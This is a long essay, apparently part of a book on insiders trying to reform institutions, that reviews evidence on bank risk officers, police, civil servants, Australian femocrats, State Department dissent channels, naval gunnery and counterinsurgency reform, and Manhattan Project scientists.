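A law that forces banks to create a post, whatever their attitude to risk, makes a better test. Congress passed such a law, the Dodd-Frank Act, in 2010 after the financial crisis. The Act and the rules that followed from it required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on their boards, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Among other things, an independent director had to chair the committee, and the risk officer had to report directly to both the committee and the chief executive.

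*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) used this law to study 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. It measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price varied from day to day, but also looked at tail risk.

They first compared changes over time. Of the 52 banks that were clearly above the $10 billion line, 14 had no suitable committee when the law passed and had to create one, while 38 already complied. The researchers calculated

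effect = (change in risk at the 14 banks) − (change in risk at the 38 banks).

As in the earlier example of factories and safety officers, the subtraction removes whatever affected both groups equally. That should include the other parts of the new law, such as tests of whether banks could survive another crisis.

They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion line, as in the earlier example of firms with 245 and 255 employees. Only the banks above the line had been forced to create a committee, so if committees reduce risk, risk should drop suddenly at the line. But these banks were less alike than the firms in the example, because they ranged from $3 billion to $17 billion in assets. The researchers corrected for size, but a $3 billion bank may differ from a $17 billion one in ways that are hard to correct for.

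Neither comparison showed a significant effect of the committees on the share-price measures. Risk fell after 2010 at both groups of banks, partly because the crisis was over, but it fell no further at the banks that had to add a committee than at the others.

The result for risk officers looked worse. Daily variation in share prices rose by 23% of its typical level at banks that had to appoint one, relative to banks that already had one. But this compares only four banks with 19 others, and the effect disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The banks that already had risk officers had suffered larger increases in risk during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. That could make the other four look as if they had become riskier. Too few banks were near the $50 billion line to use the threshold method for risk officers.

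A later version of the paper, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (*Journal of Banking & Finance*, 2024), reached the same conclusion. The researchers extended their data to 2018 and ran the comparison in 120 ways, using different measures of risk and groups of banks. They report in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) that risk was significantly lower in 3% of these comparisons, significantly higher in 14% and not significantly different in 83%. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the results show almost no sign of a reduction. The 14% is harder to attribute to chance, but the 120 comparisons reuse the same few banks, and one unusual bank could affect many of them.

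With so few banks, the researchers could have missed a small benefit. The banks with the most to gain might also have created the posts before the law required them, as a summary by LeBow College of Business (2023) points out. Some boards, once they understood their risks better, may have decided that they had been too cautious. Or the banks may have filled the posts but given them no real power, which would be decoupling. Banks' average use of the word "risk" in their filings almost doubled over the decade, but the researchers found no sign that the required posts had caused this either.

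### Having the post and having the power

The three studies asked different questions, which removes some of the contradiction between them.

| Study | Banks compared | Measure of risk | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | With and without a chief risk officer, 1995–2010 | Use of newer derivatives | Higher with an officer |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | With stronger and weaker risk functions, 1995–2010 | Mainly share losses on the worst days | Lower with a stronger function |
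| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | Forced and not forced to add a post, 2005–2015 | Mainly daily variation in share prices | No clear difference |

Pernell's and Balasubramanyan's groups studied whether a bank had a risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli mostly measured how important the post was. Ellul and Yerramilli also counted a chief lending or compliance officer who had responsibility for the whole bank, so every bank in their sample had a risk officer by 2008. Balasubramanyan and colleagues required the word "risk" in the job title, so four of the 23 largest banks still had none in 2010. Balasubramanyan's group regards its result as compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's, since a strong risk function may help even if creating a post does not.

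Whether powerful risk officers reduce risk depends partly on what they want. The officers in Pernell's study were often powerful. By her account, promotion to the executive team gave them much more influence, and they used it to encourage riskier derivatives. The findings from the crisis years fit this quite well, because highly paid risk officers were associated with higher profits, while active, experienced board committees were associated with smaller losses on the worst days. This evidence is only suggestive, because the pattern did not hold over the longer period.

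The studies may also conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. A bank can hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days if it uses some of them to insure against losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions, so the same bank could support both studies' findings.

Having a chief risk officer and a board risk committee does not guarantee that a bank will avoid large losses. JPMorgan had both in 2012, when a flawed trading strategy at its London office lost $6 billion (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). But it might have lost more without them, and a single bank cannot show what usually happens.

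*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* compares willing and unwilling banks more directly. Banks that the Dodd-Frank Act forced to create a risk committee did not become less risky afterwards, but those that had created one voluntarily had lower risk by some measures, especially if the committee's members had more expertise in risk. The researchers also interviewed committee chairs and concluded that the committees were active monitors, though chairs have an obvious reason to describe their committees that way.

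This could mean that committees work only where the board wants them to, or that cautious boards both create committees and take less risk, with the committees adding nothing. Either way, a strong risk function that a bank chose for itself is a good sign to an outsider deciding whether to trust the bank. But someone deciding whether to become its risk officer needs to know which explanation is right, because under the second the bank would be just as safe without them.

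### Risk officers and diversity staff in other industries

Evidence from outside banking is more favourable. Li, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of chief risk officer appointments on firm risk*, followed 435 listed American firms from 2006 to 2016. They found that appointing a chief risk officer reduced risk and made operations more efficient, and that efficiency improved more when the officer had more power.

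These firms chose whether and when to appoint someone, so their growing caution could again explain part of the fall in risk. The result is still plausible, because many of the risks, such as disruptions to operations, cost the firm money without earning it any, so few people oppose an officer who prevents them. A bank's risk officer has to restrain the activity that funds employees' bonuses, and in that respect is more like a safety team that wants to delay a profitable AI model.

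Diversity programmes offer another comparison, because employers have tried both assigning responsibility for diversity and training everybody. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, used federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to compare three approaches: making particular people or committees responsible for diversity, using training and feedback to reduce managers' bias, and reducing the isolation of women and minority workers. Assigning responsibility led to the broadest increases in the diversity of management, and training and feedback were the least effective. The other programmes also worked better at employers that had made someone responsible.

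Dobbin worked on both this study and the one on derivatives, but their findings seem to conflict. Putting someone in charge helped in this study, while in the derivatives study it may have encouraged everyone else to stop worrying. How the employers assigned responsibility may explain some of the difference. In later work, Kim, Kalev and Dobbin argue that diversity task forces succeed because they engage managers in finding solutions, while less successful programmes treat managers as the source of the problem. A task force of managers from several departments gives each of them part of the job to take back to their own staff. A chief risk officer can have the opposite effect if the heads of the trading desks conclude that managing risk is no longer their job.

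No study has tested this explanation by comparing the two arrangements within banks. But the explanation suggests that a candidate for such a post could ask, before accepting, whether the managers who create the risk will remain accountable for it once a risk officer arrives.

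## Reformers in government agencies

Governments cannot replace career officials as easily as a bank can replace a risk officer it finds obstructive. These officials usually keep their jobs when an election brings in leaders with different aims, so many agencies employ people who disagree with the policies they carry out. Before asking whether these people can change policy, it helps to know whether it matters who does an agency's work.

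### Police officers on the same beat

In 1970 Chicago's police force was 99% male. Black people were a third of the city's population but less than a fifth of its officers. Lawsuits led to hiring quotas in 1974, and by 1975 the Black share of new recruits had risen from around 10% to 40%. Supporters of such changes hoped the recruits would treat minority residents better. But training and the wish for promotion might instead have led them to police like their colleagues, which would be a case of absorption.

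Ba, Knox and colleagues (2021), in *The role of officer race and gender in police-civilian interactions in Chicago*, tested this with records of 2.9 million shifts worked by nearly 7,000 officers between 2012 and 2015. Black officers worked in districts with 47% more violent crime per resident, so the researchers compared only officers who had the same beat and shift, on the same day of the week, in the same month. For example, they might compare a Black officer and a white officer who both patrolled one small area on Tuesday nights in January 2012. The department fixed its rotation of days off before the year began, so officers could not easily avoid dangerous nights.

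Black officers made 29% fewer stops and 21% fewer arrests than white officers in the same conditions, and used force 32% less often. Hispanic officers made 6% fewer stops and 5% fewer arrests than white officers, and used force 12% less often. Women made 7% fewer arrests than men and used force 28% less often. Most of the difference between Black and white officers was in how they treated Black civilians, and in enforcement that is left to officers' discretion, such as stops for "suspicious behavior" and drug arrests. Black officers enforced the law against violent crime only slightly less than white officers did.

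So the job had not made these officers all alike, but the study does not explain why they differed. An outside expert quoted in Science News' *Black, Hispanic and female police use force less often* pointed out that civilians may also respond differently to different officers. The study also did not measure whether any officers wanted to reform the police. *Who are the Police?* (Ba, Kaplan and colleagues, 2022) warns that race may be only a crude guide to an officer's views.

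The department as a whole also still had serious problems. In 2014, in the middle of the study period, an officer killed a Black teenager, Laquan McDonald, and an attempted cover-up followed. Critics condemned the department's "code of silence", although by 2016 nearly half its officers were Black or Hispanic. An officer can decide alone not to stop someone, but changing how the department handles misconduct requires other people's agreement.

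### Officials whose party is out of power

*Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023) comes closer to measuring disagreement, by matching the personnel records of American federal officials from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Political appointees, who hold about 0.24% of federal positions, changed with the president, but the party balance among career civil servants barely moved. As a result, many career civil servants worked for a president from the other party at any given time.

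To see whether this affected their work, the researchers looked at more than a million contracts for services and construction. They measured how far each one exceeded its expected cost:

cost overrun = (actual cost − initial cost) / initial cost.

The average overrun was 18.6%. The researchers then compared each procurement officer's contracts under presidents of the officer's own party with the same officer's contracts under other presidents. As in the panel studies of banks, this removes the effect of lasting differences between officers. Overruns were about one percentage point higher when the officer and president were from different parties, or roughly $11,000 on a $1 million contract. Complex contracts handled by these mismatched officers were also more likely to run late. The effect was about the same size for Democrats and Republicans.

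The mismatched officers did not seem to have harder contracts or heavier workloads. In a separate government survey, federal employees reported less effort and less attachment to their agency's mission when the other party held the White House. Low morale is therefore a more likely explanation than sabotage, though the evidence for it is indirect.

This result is discouraging for reformers. A contract that runs over budget costs taxpayers money, but it does not move the president's policy towards what the officer would prefer. Most of these officers were probably not trying to change anything, and the average effect is small. Still, someone who stays in an agency to resist may end up doing the job slightly worse and changing nothing.

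### Australia's femocrats

The feminists who entered the Australian public service in the 1970s, whom Australians called femocrats, had a clearer plan. Sara Dowse, who became head of a new women's section in the prime minister's department in 1974, recalled in *So what are feminists to do?* (Inside Story, 2014) that feminists of that decade entered institutions intending to turn them inside out.

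In 1973 the Australian prime minister, Gough Whitlam, appointed Elizabeth Reid as his adviser on women. Many activists in the Women's Liberation movement distrusted the offer, and BroadAgenda reports that some saw working in the system as close to sleeping with the enemy. Reid thought that no head of government had ever asked the movement what needed doing, and she saw the offer as a challenge to the movement.

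Reid's main idea was that someone should check every cabinet proposal for its effect on women. Sawer's *Femocrats and ecorats* gives the example of a department that might propose to save money on public transport by keeping only the profitable rush-hour routes. A women's unit would point out that women had less access to cars and made more journeys at other times. To check proposals across the government, femocrats built a central office in the prime minister's department and units in other departments.

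*Australia* (Sawer 2007) describes what the femocrats, feminists who worked in government, achieved. Governments began to pay for women's refuges, rape crisis centres and health centres. From 1984 the federal government published an analysis of how its budget affected women, and every state and territory later did the same. Sawer cites a comparison of 36 democracies in which Australia and Canada had the most comprehensive policies on violence against women. Its explanation was that both countries had a strong women's movement outside government and effective women's units inside it. The comparison is better evidence than the femocrats' own accounts, though countries with strong movements might have adopted many of the policies without the units.

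Femocrats also had to accept policies they would not have chosen. They wanted the government to spend more on poor single parents, but politicians refused because they thought such parents were unpopular with voters. One senior femocrat therefore designed a scheme in which the tax office collected money from the absent parent. It raised many single parents' incomes, but feminists outside government disliked it because it kept women financially tied to former partners. Fathers' anger about the scheme also helped create a men's rights movement that later lobbied successfully against feminist policies.

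Critics on the left thought that the femocrats had been coopted. *Office of the status of (one) woman?*, an article in the socialist newspaper *Green Left*, complained that feminists in the bureaucracy kept silent when the government cut the central office's funding. Cooptation could explain their silence, but so could the risk of losing their jobs for attacking the government in public. In *Sisters in suits*, Horvath (1993) replied to an earlier version of the charge. She argued that most of the pressure for women's units had come from liberal feminists, so the units could hardly have been a device to deflect a revolution.

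The units depended heavily on who was in power. In the 1970s a conservative government moved the central office from the prime minister's department to a ministry that ranked 26th out of 27, and Dowse resigned over it. Labor moved it back in 1983, according to the Australian Women's Register. After John Howard's conservative coalition won in 1996, it cut the office's budget by about 40% and closed women's units across the government, including one that had existed since 1963. In 2004 it moved the office out of the department again. Another conservative government returned it in 2013.

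Howard's government justified the closures by appealing to "gender mainstreaming", the idea that every official should consider how policies affect women. The United Nations had promoted this idea to strengthen work on women's policy, but in Australia it became a way to get rid of the specialists, and the officials who now had the responsibility received little training for it. Banks may have the opposite problem, where appointing a specialist encourages everyone else to relax.

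### Working against superiors in secret

Femocrats mostly worked through their official posts. Other officials work covertly against their superiors' wishes, a practice that Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, calls guerrilla government. They may leak documents, write testimony for pressure groups, or be slow to carry out an order. Officials seem more likely to do this when they have few ways to object openly and believe that resigning would make the policy worse.

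In one of O'Leary's cases, three scientists at the US Department of the Interior and one at Nevada's wildlife agency wanted more water for the state's wetlands. Their superiors opposed this. The four secretly built support outside their agencies, and Congress passed a bill that dedicated water to the wetlands, although their superiors had testified against it. It is hard to say how much the scientists contributed, since environmental groups and politicians also supported the bill.

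The ethical problem is that an agency's leaders answer to elected politicians, who answer to voters. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021), an essay by a civil servant who faced this conflict, asks whether an official's main duty is to the government of the day, even when it may be breaking the law or deceiving the public, or to some wider public good. An official who secretly chooses the wider public good is accountable to nobody. Police officers who ignore limits on the use of force may also sincerely believe they are protecting the public.

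The Nevada case is easier to defend than most because the secret work led to public decisions. Congress voted on the bill, and Nevada's voters approved related measures in a referendum. By contrast, scientists in the Seattle office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) under President Reagan planned together without their political superiors' knowledge and did not carry out orders they disagreed with. Voters and legislators had no chance to overrule them, however good their reasons were.

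### Official channels for dissent

An agency can reduce the temptation to work in secret by giving staff an approved way to object. Cox (2025) argues in *Leading with dissent* that leaders who listen may face less guerrilla government. The best-known attempt is the US State Department's Dissent Channel, set up in 1971 and 1972, when many officials had doubts about the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send objections about foreign policy to the department's leaders. The secretary of state has to respond within 90 days, according to The Nation's *The History of the State Department’s Dissent Channel*, and the department's manual promised strict protection from reprisals.

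In April 1971, staff at the American consulate in Dacca, in what was then East Pakistan, sent what is often called the first message in the State Department's Dissent Channel. They warned of mass killings and urged their government to act against the Pakistani army's violence. The consul general, Archer Blood, endorsed the message. He did not know that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a secret go-between with China. According to the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, the government recalled Blood and his career suffered. American policy did not change, though The Foreign Service Journal (2023) credits the telegram with winning support inside the department and helping to create the channel.

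Later dissents have a similar record. Diplomats objected to the invasion of Iraq, 51 diplomats called for a tougher policy on Syria in 2016, and about 1,000 signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in 2017. None of these dissents appears to have shifted policy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). But dissent messages are confidential, and the ones that become public often come from people who were losing the argument. The Foreign Service Journal says that some dissents influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later, which is plausible but very hard to check.

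How much diplomats use the channel depends on who is in charge. They sent 75 messages in the four years of the Carter administration (about 19 a year) and 84 in the twelve years of Reagan and the first President Bush (seven a year), according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011). The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* reported that many officers in the Reagan years said they were afraid to use it. If this pattern is general, the leaders who most need warnings will receive the fewest through such a channel.

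Conditions have worsened under the second Trump administration. Training for new staff no longer mentions the channel, according to AlterNet's *US diplomatic capacity is being 'decimated from within' as morale plummets*, which summarises a New York Times report. In the American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey with 1,061 responses, some diplomats said that reports from abroad had to fit Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The union opposes the administration's changes, and unhappy members may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence that this happens than of how often it happens.

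At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear plants, an employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a differing professional opinion. A panel examines the argument, a senior manager has to rule on it, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed one arguing that the plant should not run until its owner had shown that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014.

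Peck may have been wrong, so his losing does not prove that the process failed. He did get a technical review and a decision with reasons, which outsiders could later examine. Filing an objection is still personally risky, and some employees who did so have reported reprisals.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a dissent channel for any future government project to build very powerful AI. The channel would have to resolve disputes as well as report them, and a stand-in could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. Anonymity would be hard to keep in a small technical team, where colleagues may recognise whose argument it is. But a duty to reach a decision would at least make objections harder to ignore.

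### The open letters of 2025

In June 2025 more than 300 employees of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, backed the Bethesda Declaration, many of them anonymously. The declaration protested against the cancellation of research grants and other changes. Three weeks later EPA employees published a Declaration of Dissent, accusing their leaders of ignoring scientific evidence and objecting to the dismantling of the agency's research office.

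The two agencies at first responded differently. The NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, said that the declaration contained misconceptions but that respectful dissent was productive, and he met some of the signatories. The EPA put about 140 signatories on leave within days, and later dismissed several and suspended others without pay. In November 2025, however, the NIH put Jenna Norton, one of the declaration's leading organisers, on leave.

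Neither letter clearly changed policy. The EPA announced that it would close its research office less than three weeks after its staff objected to the plan. In February 2026 the agency repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for its climate rules. The NIH restored many grants in the summer of 2025, but only after researchers and state governments sued and a federal judge ruled in their favour. In August the Supreme Court put part of that ruling on hold. The letters may have helped in other ways, such as by telling journalists and legislators what was happening. The signatories' main protection was the law on civil servants' speech and whistleblowing, which can take years to enforce.

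### Outside allies, legal mandates and secure jobs

The Australian women's units with powerful allies outside the bureaucracy did better than the rest. In the late 1990s, while Howard's government was closing other women's units, two units for rural women briefly flourished. The Nationals, the rural party that Howard needed in his coalition, protected them. Rural women were also the only group to win funding for an additional national body after the government cut the number of women's organisations it funded to three. City feminists had no such influence over the government, and their marches no longer drew large crowds. Few people protested when the New South Wales government abolished its women's department in 2004, which may have encouraged Howard to demote the federal office later that year.

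Femocrats and their allies achieved more lasting change by getting rights into law than by getting units set up in government, because a law is harder to remove than an office. Howard could close the units without asking parliament, but his government at first failed to weaken the Sex Discrimination Act because it did not control the Senate. However, it renewed its plans to amend the act once it had won control of both houses in 2005.

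Secure jobs let officials disagree without leaving. Spenkuch and colleagues found that serving under a president of the other party did not meaningfully affect civil servants' pay or their chances of being transferred away from Washington. But their data end in 2019, and job protection depends on leaders' willingness to respect it. The American Foreign Service Association estimates that the number of senior American diplomats fell by about 40% between January 2025 and October 2026, from roughly 1,200 to 725.

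A secure job also does not guarantee influence. Two years after its demotion, Australia's office for women still employed about 50 people. Many of them ran useful programmes on issues such as domestic violence, but they no longer checked the rest of the government's plans.

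## Reformers in armed forces and weapons projects

An officer who disagrees with how their service fights has fewer options than a civil servant. Disobeying an order is a crime, and the senior officers who would have to accept the criticism also decide who gets promoted. Armies and navies still sometimes change how they fight, and political scientists have argued for decades about who makes them change.

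### Two theories of military change

Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) gives civilians most of the credit for changes in how militaries fight. Officers have built their careers on the current doctrine, so they seldom replace it themselves. Doctrine changes when political leaders become worried enough about losing a war to step in. Politicians rarely know enough to design new tactics, so they often rely on a maverick, an officer with unorthodox ideas and the technical knowledge they lack.

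Stephen Rosen thought that scholars had overstated civilian intervention. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), he argued that armed forces change in peacetime when respected senior officers create a new path to promotion for juniors who practise the new way of fighting. Suppose a navy has 20 admirals, all former battleship captains, and two retire each year. If the navy gives one of the two vacancies to a submarine officer each year, half of its admirals will be submariners after ten years. This kind of change doesn't require orders from politicians, but it is slow.

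Under either theory, a lone dissenter is unlikely to win by argument alone. If Posen is right, even a junior officer detested by colleagues can win quickly with the support of a powerful civilian. If Rosen is right, that support is not enough, because other officers can wait for the politician to leave, and it may also make the dissenter look disloyal. In that case, the dissenter would do better to convince a respected admiral, and the best sign of success would be a change in who gets promoted.

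### William Sims and naval gunnery

In the 1890s, a ship's gunner set his gun at a fixed angle and waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target. He had to press the firing button slightly early to allow for his reaction time. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, American ships hit with only 121 of the 9,500 shots they fired at various close ranges, or about 1.3%, according to the historian Elting Morison. Morison (1950) gives the best-known account of how this changed.

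In 1898 Percy Scott, a British captain, noticed that one of his gunners shot better than the rest in rough weather. The man was unconsciously turning the wheel that raised and lowered the gun to make up for the ship's roll. Scott changed the gears so that every gunner could do this easily, and mounted the telescopic sight so that it no longer hit the gunner in the eye when the gun recoiled. Gunners could now keep the gun on the target all the time, a method that became known as continuous-aim firing.

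William Sims, an American lieutenant, learned the method from Scott on the China Station in 1900. He tried it on his own ship, with excellent results, and sent 13 long reports to Washington over two years. Officials at first filed them without replying. Sims then made his language deliberately shocking and sent copies to other officers, which forced the Bureau of Ordnance, the office in charge of the navy's guns, to answer.

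The bureau's chief replied that American equipment was as good as the British, so any fault must lie with the ships' officers, who were responsible for training. He also said that continuous-aim firing was impossible, although some British and American ships were already using it. In the bureau's test on dry land, five men could not move a six-inch gun fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds. At sea, however, a heavy gun's inertia tends to keep it pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the crew needs much less force.

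Sims wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt in November 1901, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. Roosevelt brought him home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice. In 1899 five ships had fired at an old lightship for five minutes each, from 1,600 yards, and hit its sails twice. Six years later a single gunner hit a target 15 times in one minute at the same range. Comparing a squadron with one outstanding gunner exaggerates the improvement, but Morison still estimates that the British and American navies overall improved about thirtyfold.

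Morison concluded that Sims's success supported the naval writer Alfred Thayer Mahan's view that no military service can reform itself. That fits Posen's theory well, since a civilian overruled the bureau on a maverick's advice. But Sims also had help inside the navy. Hone (2013) notes in *A WWI Naval Officer's Story* that the admiral commanding the Asiatic Fleet made sure Sims's reports reached Washington, and that another admiral, Henry Taylor, got him the inspector's job. Roosevelt also already knew Sims's work. As assistant secretary of the navy a few years earlier, he had admired the reports Sims sent from Paris as naval attaché. Most lieutenants who wrote to the president would not have had these advantages.

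Later events fit Rosen's theory better. Before the reform, other officers did not take gunnery officers very seriously. After 1903 the gunnery officer became one of the most important people on a ship, and the navy's promotion lists soon reflected this. Officers now had a reason to care about gunnery that did not depend on Roosevelt.

Sims does well on the four-part test. His objection and the change are both on record, and the bureau's reply makes it unlikely that it was about to adopt the method anyway. An earlier case hints at what another officer would have done in Sims's place. In 1892 Bradley Fiske, an inventive officer, put the first telescopic sight on a ship and sketched a vague version of continuous-aim firing. When his commanding officer declared the sight useless, Fiske turned to another invention instead of fighting for it. But the navy had issued new gunnery instructions in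 September 1900, which the U.S. Naval Institute's *Gunnery and Turret Design* (1921) calls the first real start on systematic training. The British were also improving so visibly that the Americans would probably have copied them eventually. Sims can perhaps take credit for making the change happen years sooner.

### The US Army and counterinsurgency

Counterinsurgency means fighting rebels who live among civilians, which usually requires protecting and governing those civilians as well as killing rebels. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, its army had not published a formal counterinsurgency manual for almost 20 years. Conrad Crane, a military historian, told the Army News Service that the existing doctrine came from El Salvador in the 1980s and did not suit large American forces (*Army, Marine Corps unveil counterinsurgency field manual*, 2006).

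The army published a temporary manual in October 2004, which it had to replace within two years. By the time the review began in late 2005, Lieutenant General David Petraeus had served two tours in Iraq and taken command of Fort Leavenworth, where the army writes its doctrine. He chose Crane, a West Point classmate, to lead the writing, and worked with James Mattis, a Marine general. Crane recruited academics and veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan, who produced a draft in two months, according to *The Evolution and Importance of Army/Marine Corps Field Manual 3-24, Counterinsurgency*. In February 2006 journalists, academics and human rights advocates came to Leavenworth to criticise the draft.

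The manual also met opposition inside the army. One of its authors recalled in FORCE's *Counterterrorism is cheaper than counterinsurgency* that the army's intelligence centre disliked some of the proposals and delayed publication by a couple of months. Petraeus eventually ordered the centre's commander to send a team to settle the differences, and the author thought this improved the manual. Sims could not have given the Bureau of Ordnance such an order. The army and the Marines published the manual in December 2006.

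Promotion came more slowly for officers who practised counterinsurgency. Colonel H.R. McMaster had won control of the Iraqi city of Tal Afar from al-Qaeda with methods that became a model for other commanders. Promotion boards still passed him over for brigadier general twice, according to Time. Peter Mansoor, another colonel known for counterinsurgency, was also passed over and left for a university post.

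In late 2007 the army secretary, Pete Geren, and the army's chief of staff, George Casey, made the unusual request that Petraeus leave Iraq briefly to chair the next board. Geren, a civilian, told the board to stress innovation, according to Outside the Beltway's *H.R. McMaster Gets Third Star, Charge of Army Future*. The board chose McMaster and several other counterinsurgency specialists from more than 1,000 colonels.

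McMaster's promotion is fairly good evidence that the choice of board mattered, because two other boards had passed him over. It is not conclusive, since by then he had another year's record and the war in Iraq was going better, which made his methods look more attractive.

Much of this episode fits Rosen's theory. Petraeus, a respected general, produced the new doctrine and then helped to promote the people who practised it. But he could help promote them only because a civilian and the chief of staff put him in charge of the promotion board. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, also backed the manual in public. Petraeus was a three-star general in charge of doctrine, and the army had to replace its temporary manual anyway, so he was not a lone dissenter. McMaster comes closer to being one, and his methods alone did not get him promoted.

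The manual guided the army's counterinsurgency operations for eight years, according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC and the Release of FM 3-24, Counterinsurgency*. But the army was fighting insurgents for much of that time, so it may have adapted to those wars without changing its view of which wars it should prepare for. Enthusiasm for counterinsurgency was already fading while Petraeus was director of the CIA, judging by the title of a World Politics Review article, *Counterinsurgency*. The promotions may have outlasted the doctrine. McMaster later received his third star and responsibility for planning the army's future, though he could have used that post to prepare for a different kind of war.

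### Feminists in the military and the Catholic Church

Sims could write to the president, who had the power to overrule his superiors, but many insiders have no such outside authority to appeal to. In *Faithful and Fearless* (1998), the political scientist Mary Fainsod Katzenstein studied what difference this makes, drawing on interviews with more than 100 women in the American military and the Catholic Church, including combat pilots, senior officers and nuns. Both institutions are hierarchical and insist on obedience, and women in both often felt isolated and demeaned.

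Women in the military took their complaints to the courts and Congress, while feminists in the church wrote and organised workshops and conferences to rethink what faith and justice mean. Katzenstein attributes the difference to the law, which regulates the military but not the church. A pilot barred from a post could ask a judge or legislator to order a change, but a nun who thought women should be priests could only try to persuade people.

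Access to outside authority probably also affects what reformers ask for. A court can enforce equal treatment under existing rules but will not change the army's purpose, so servicewomen who relied on courts had reason to keep their demands within the law. Church feminists had no such reason, and their ideas were more radical. But women could already be military officers, while the church did not ordain them, and people excluded from an institution's leadership may become more radical whether or not they can sue.

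Outside authorities can also come to oppose reforms they previously supported. During President Trump's second term, the government has removed several high-ranking women from the military and dismantled various nondiscrimination programmes, according to AP's *As US debates gender roles, some women in male-led faiths dig in*. The Catholic Church still does not allow women to be priests. Women in the military won more than women in the Church, but some of their gains depended on politicians' continuing support.

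### The Manhattan Project before August 1945

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would build one first. General Leslie Groves ran the project and kept its work secret even from most of its staff. When the German threat disappeared, some of the scientists tried to influence what happened to the bomb.

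Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their own project, Rotblat asked to go home to Britain. The security service produced a thick file accusing him of spying. He showed that its main claims were false, but the head of intelligence still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that everyone was to believe he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

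Rotblat's departure put little pressure on the project, because colleagues who did not know his reasons could not follow his example. Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. From earlier and later conversations, Rotblat thought that those who shared his doubts had stayed mostly out of scientific curiosity, while others believed the bomb would save American lives or feared for their careers. Most scientists, in his view, had no moral scruples about the work. He was looking back after 40 years and had a reason to think well of his choice, but his account of their motives is plausible. Scientists could also become comfortable with weapons work over time, as the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson later found at the Livermore laboratory.

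Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory objected without resigning. Their main work was finished, so they had more time for second thoughts than colleagues elsewhere. In June 1945 a committee of seven under James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, sent the government a secret report. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists abroad already knew the basic physics. It also argued that only international control could prevent an arms race, and that other countries would not trust a government that had used such a weapon without warning. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island.

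The committee also argued that if international control failed, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because revealing it would start an arms race. This was a serious strategic argument as well as a moral one, though it depended on guesses about how other governments would react.

Franck took the report to Washington on June 12 to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. One of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was away, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) describes. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb would probably save. It is unclear whether Stimson ever read the report. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already recommended on June 1 that the military use it as soon as possible and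 without warning.

The government did seek advice from other scientists. Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence sat on a panel that considered a demonstration. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." They also said they had no special competence in political and military questions. On June 21, the Interim Committee agreed with them about using the bomb. But the panel had also recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand and inviting suggestions for cooperation. On Russia, the committee recommended only that President Truman mention at the Potsdam conference that the United States was preparing to use a new kind of weapon, according to OSTI. Even the scientists closest to the decision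 seem to have had most influence where they agreed with what officials already wanted.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach Truman directly. In 1939, before the project existed, he had written the letter that Albert Einstein signed urging President Roosevelt to look into atomic weapons. But he now worked for the project, and Groves insisted that any petition go through official channels.

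Szilard's first draft opposed any use of the bomb. The milder final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), was dated July 17 and signed by 70 people in Chicago. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The military stopped people from circulating the petition at the project's Oak Ridge site, arguing that it revealed the existence of a usable bomb. Oppenheimer talked Edward Teller out of collecting signatures at Los Alamos.

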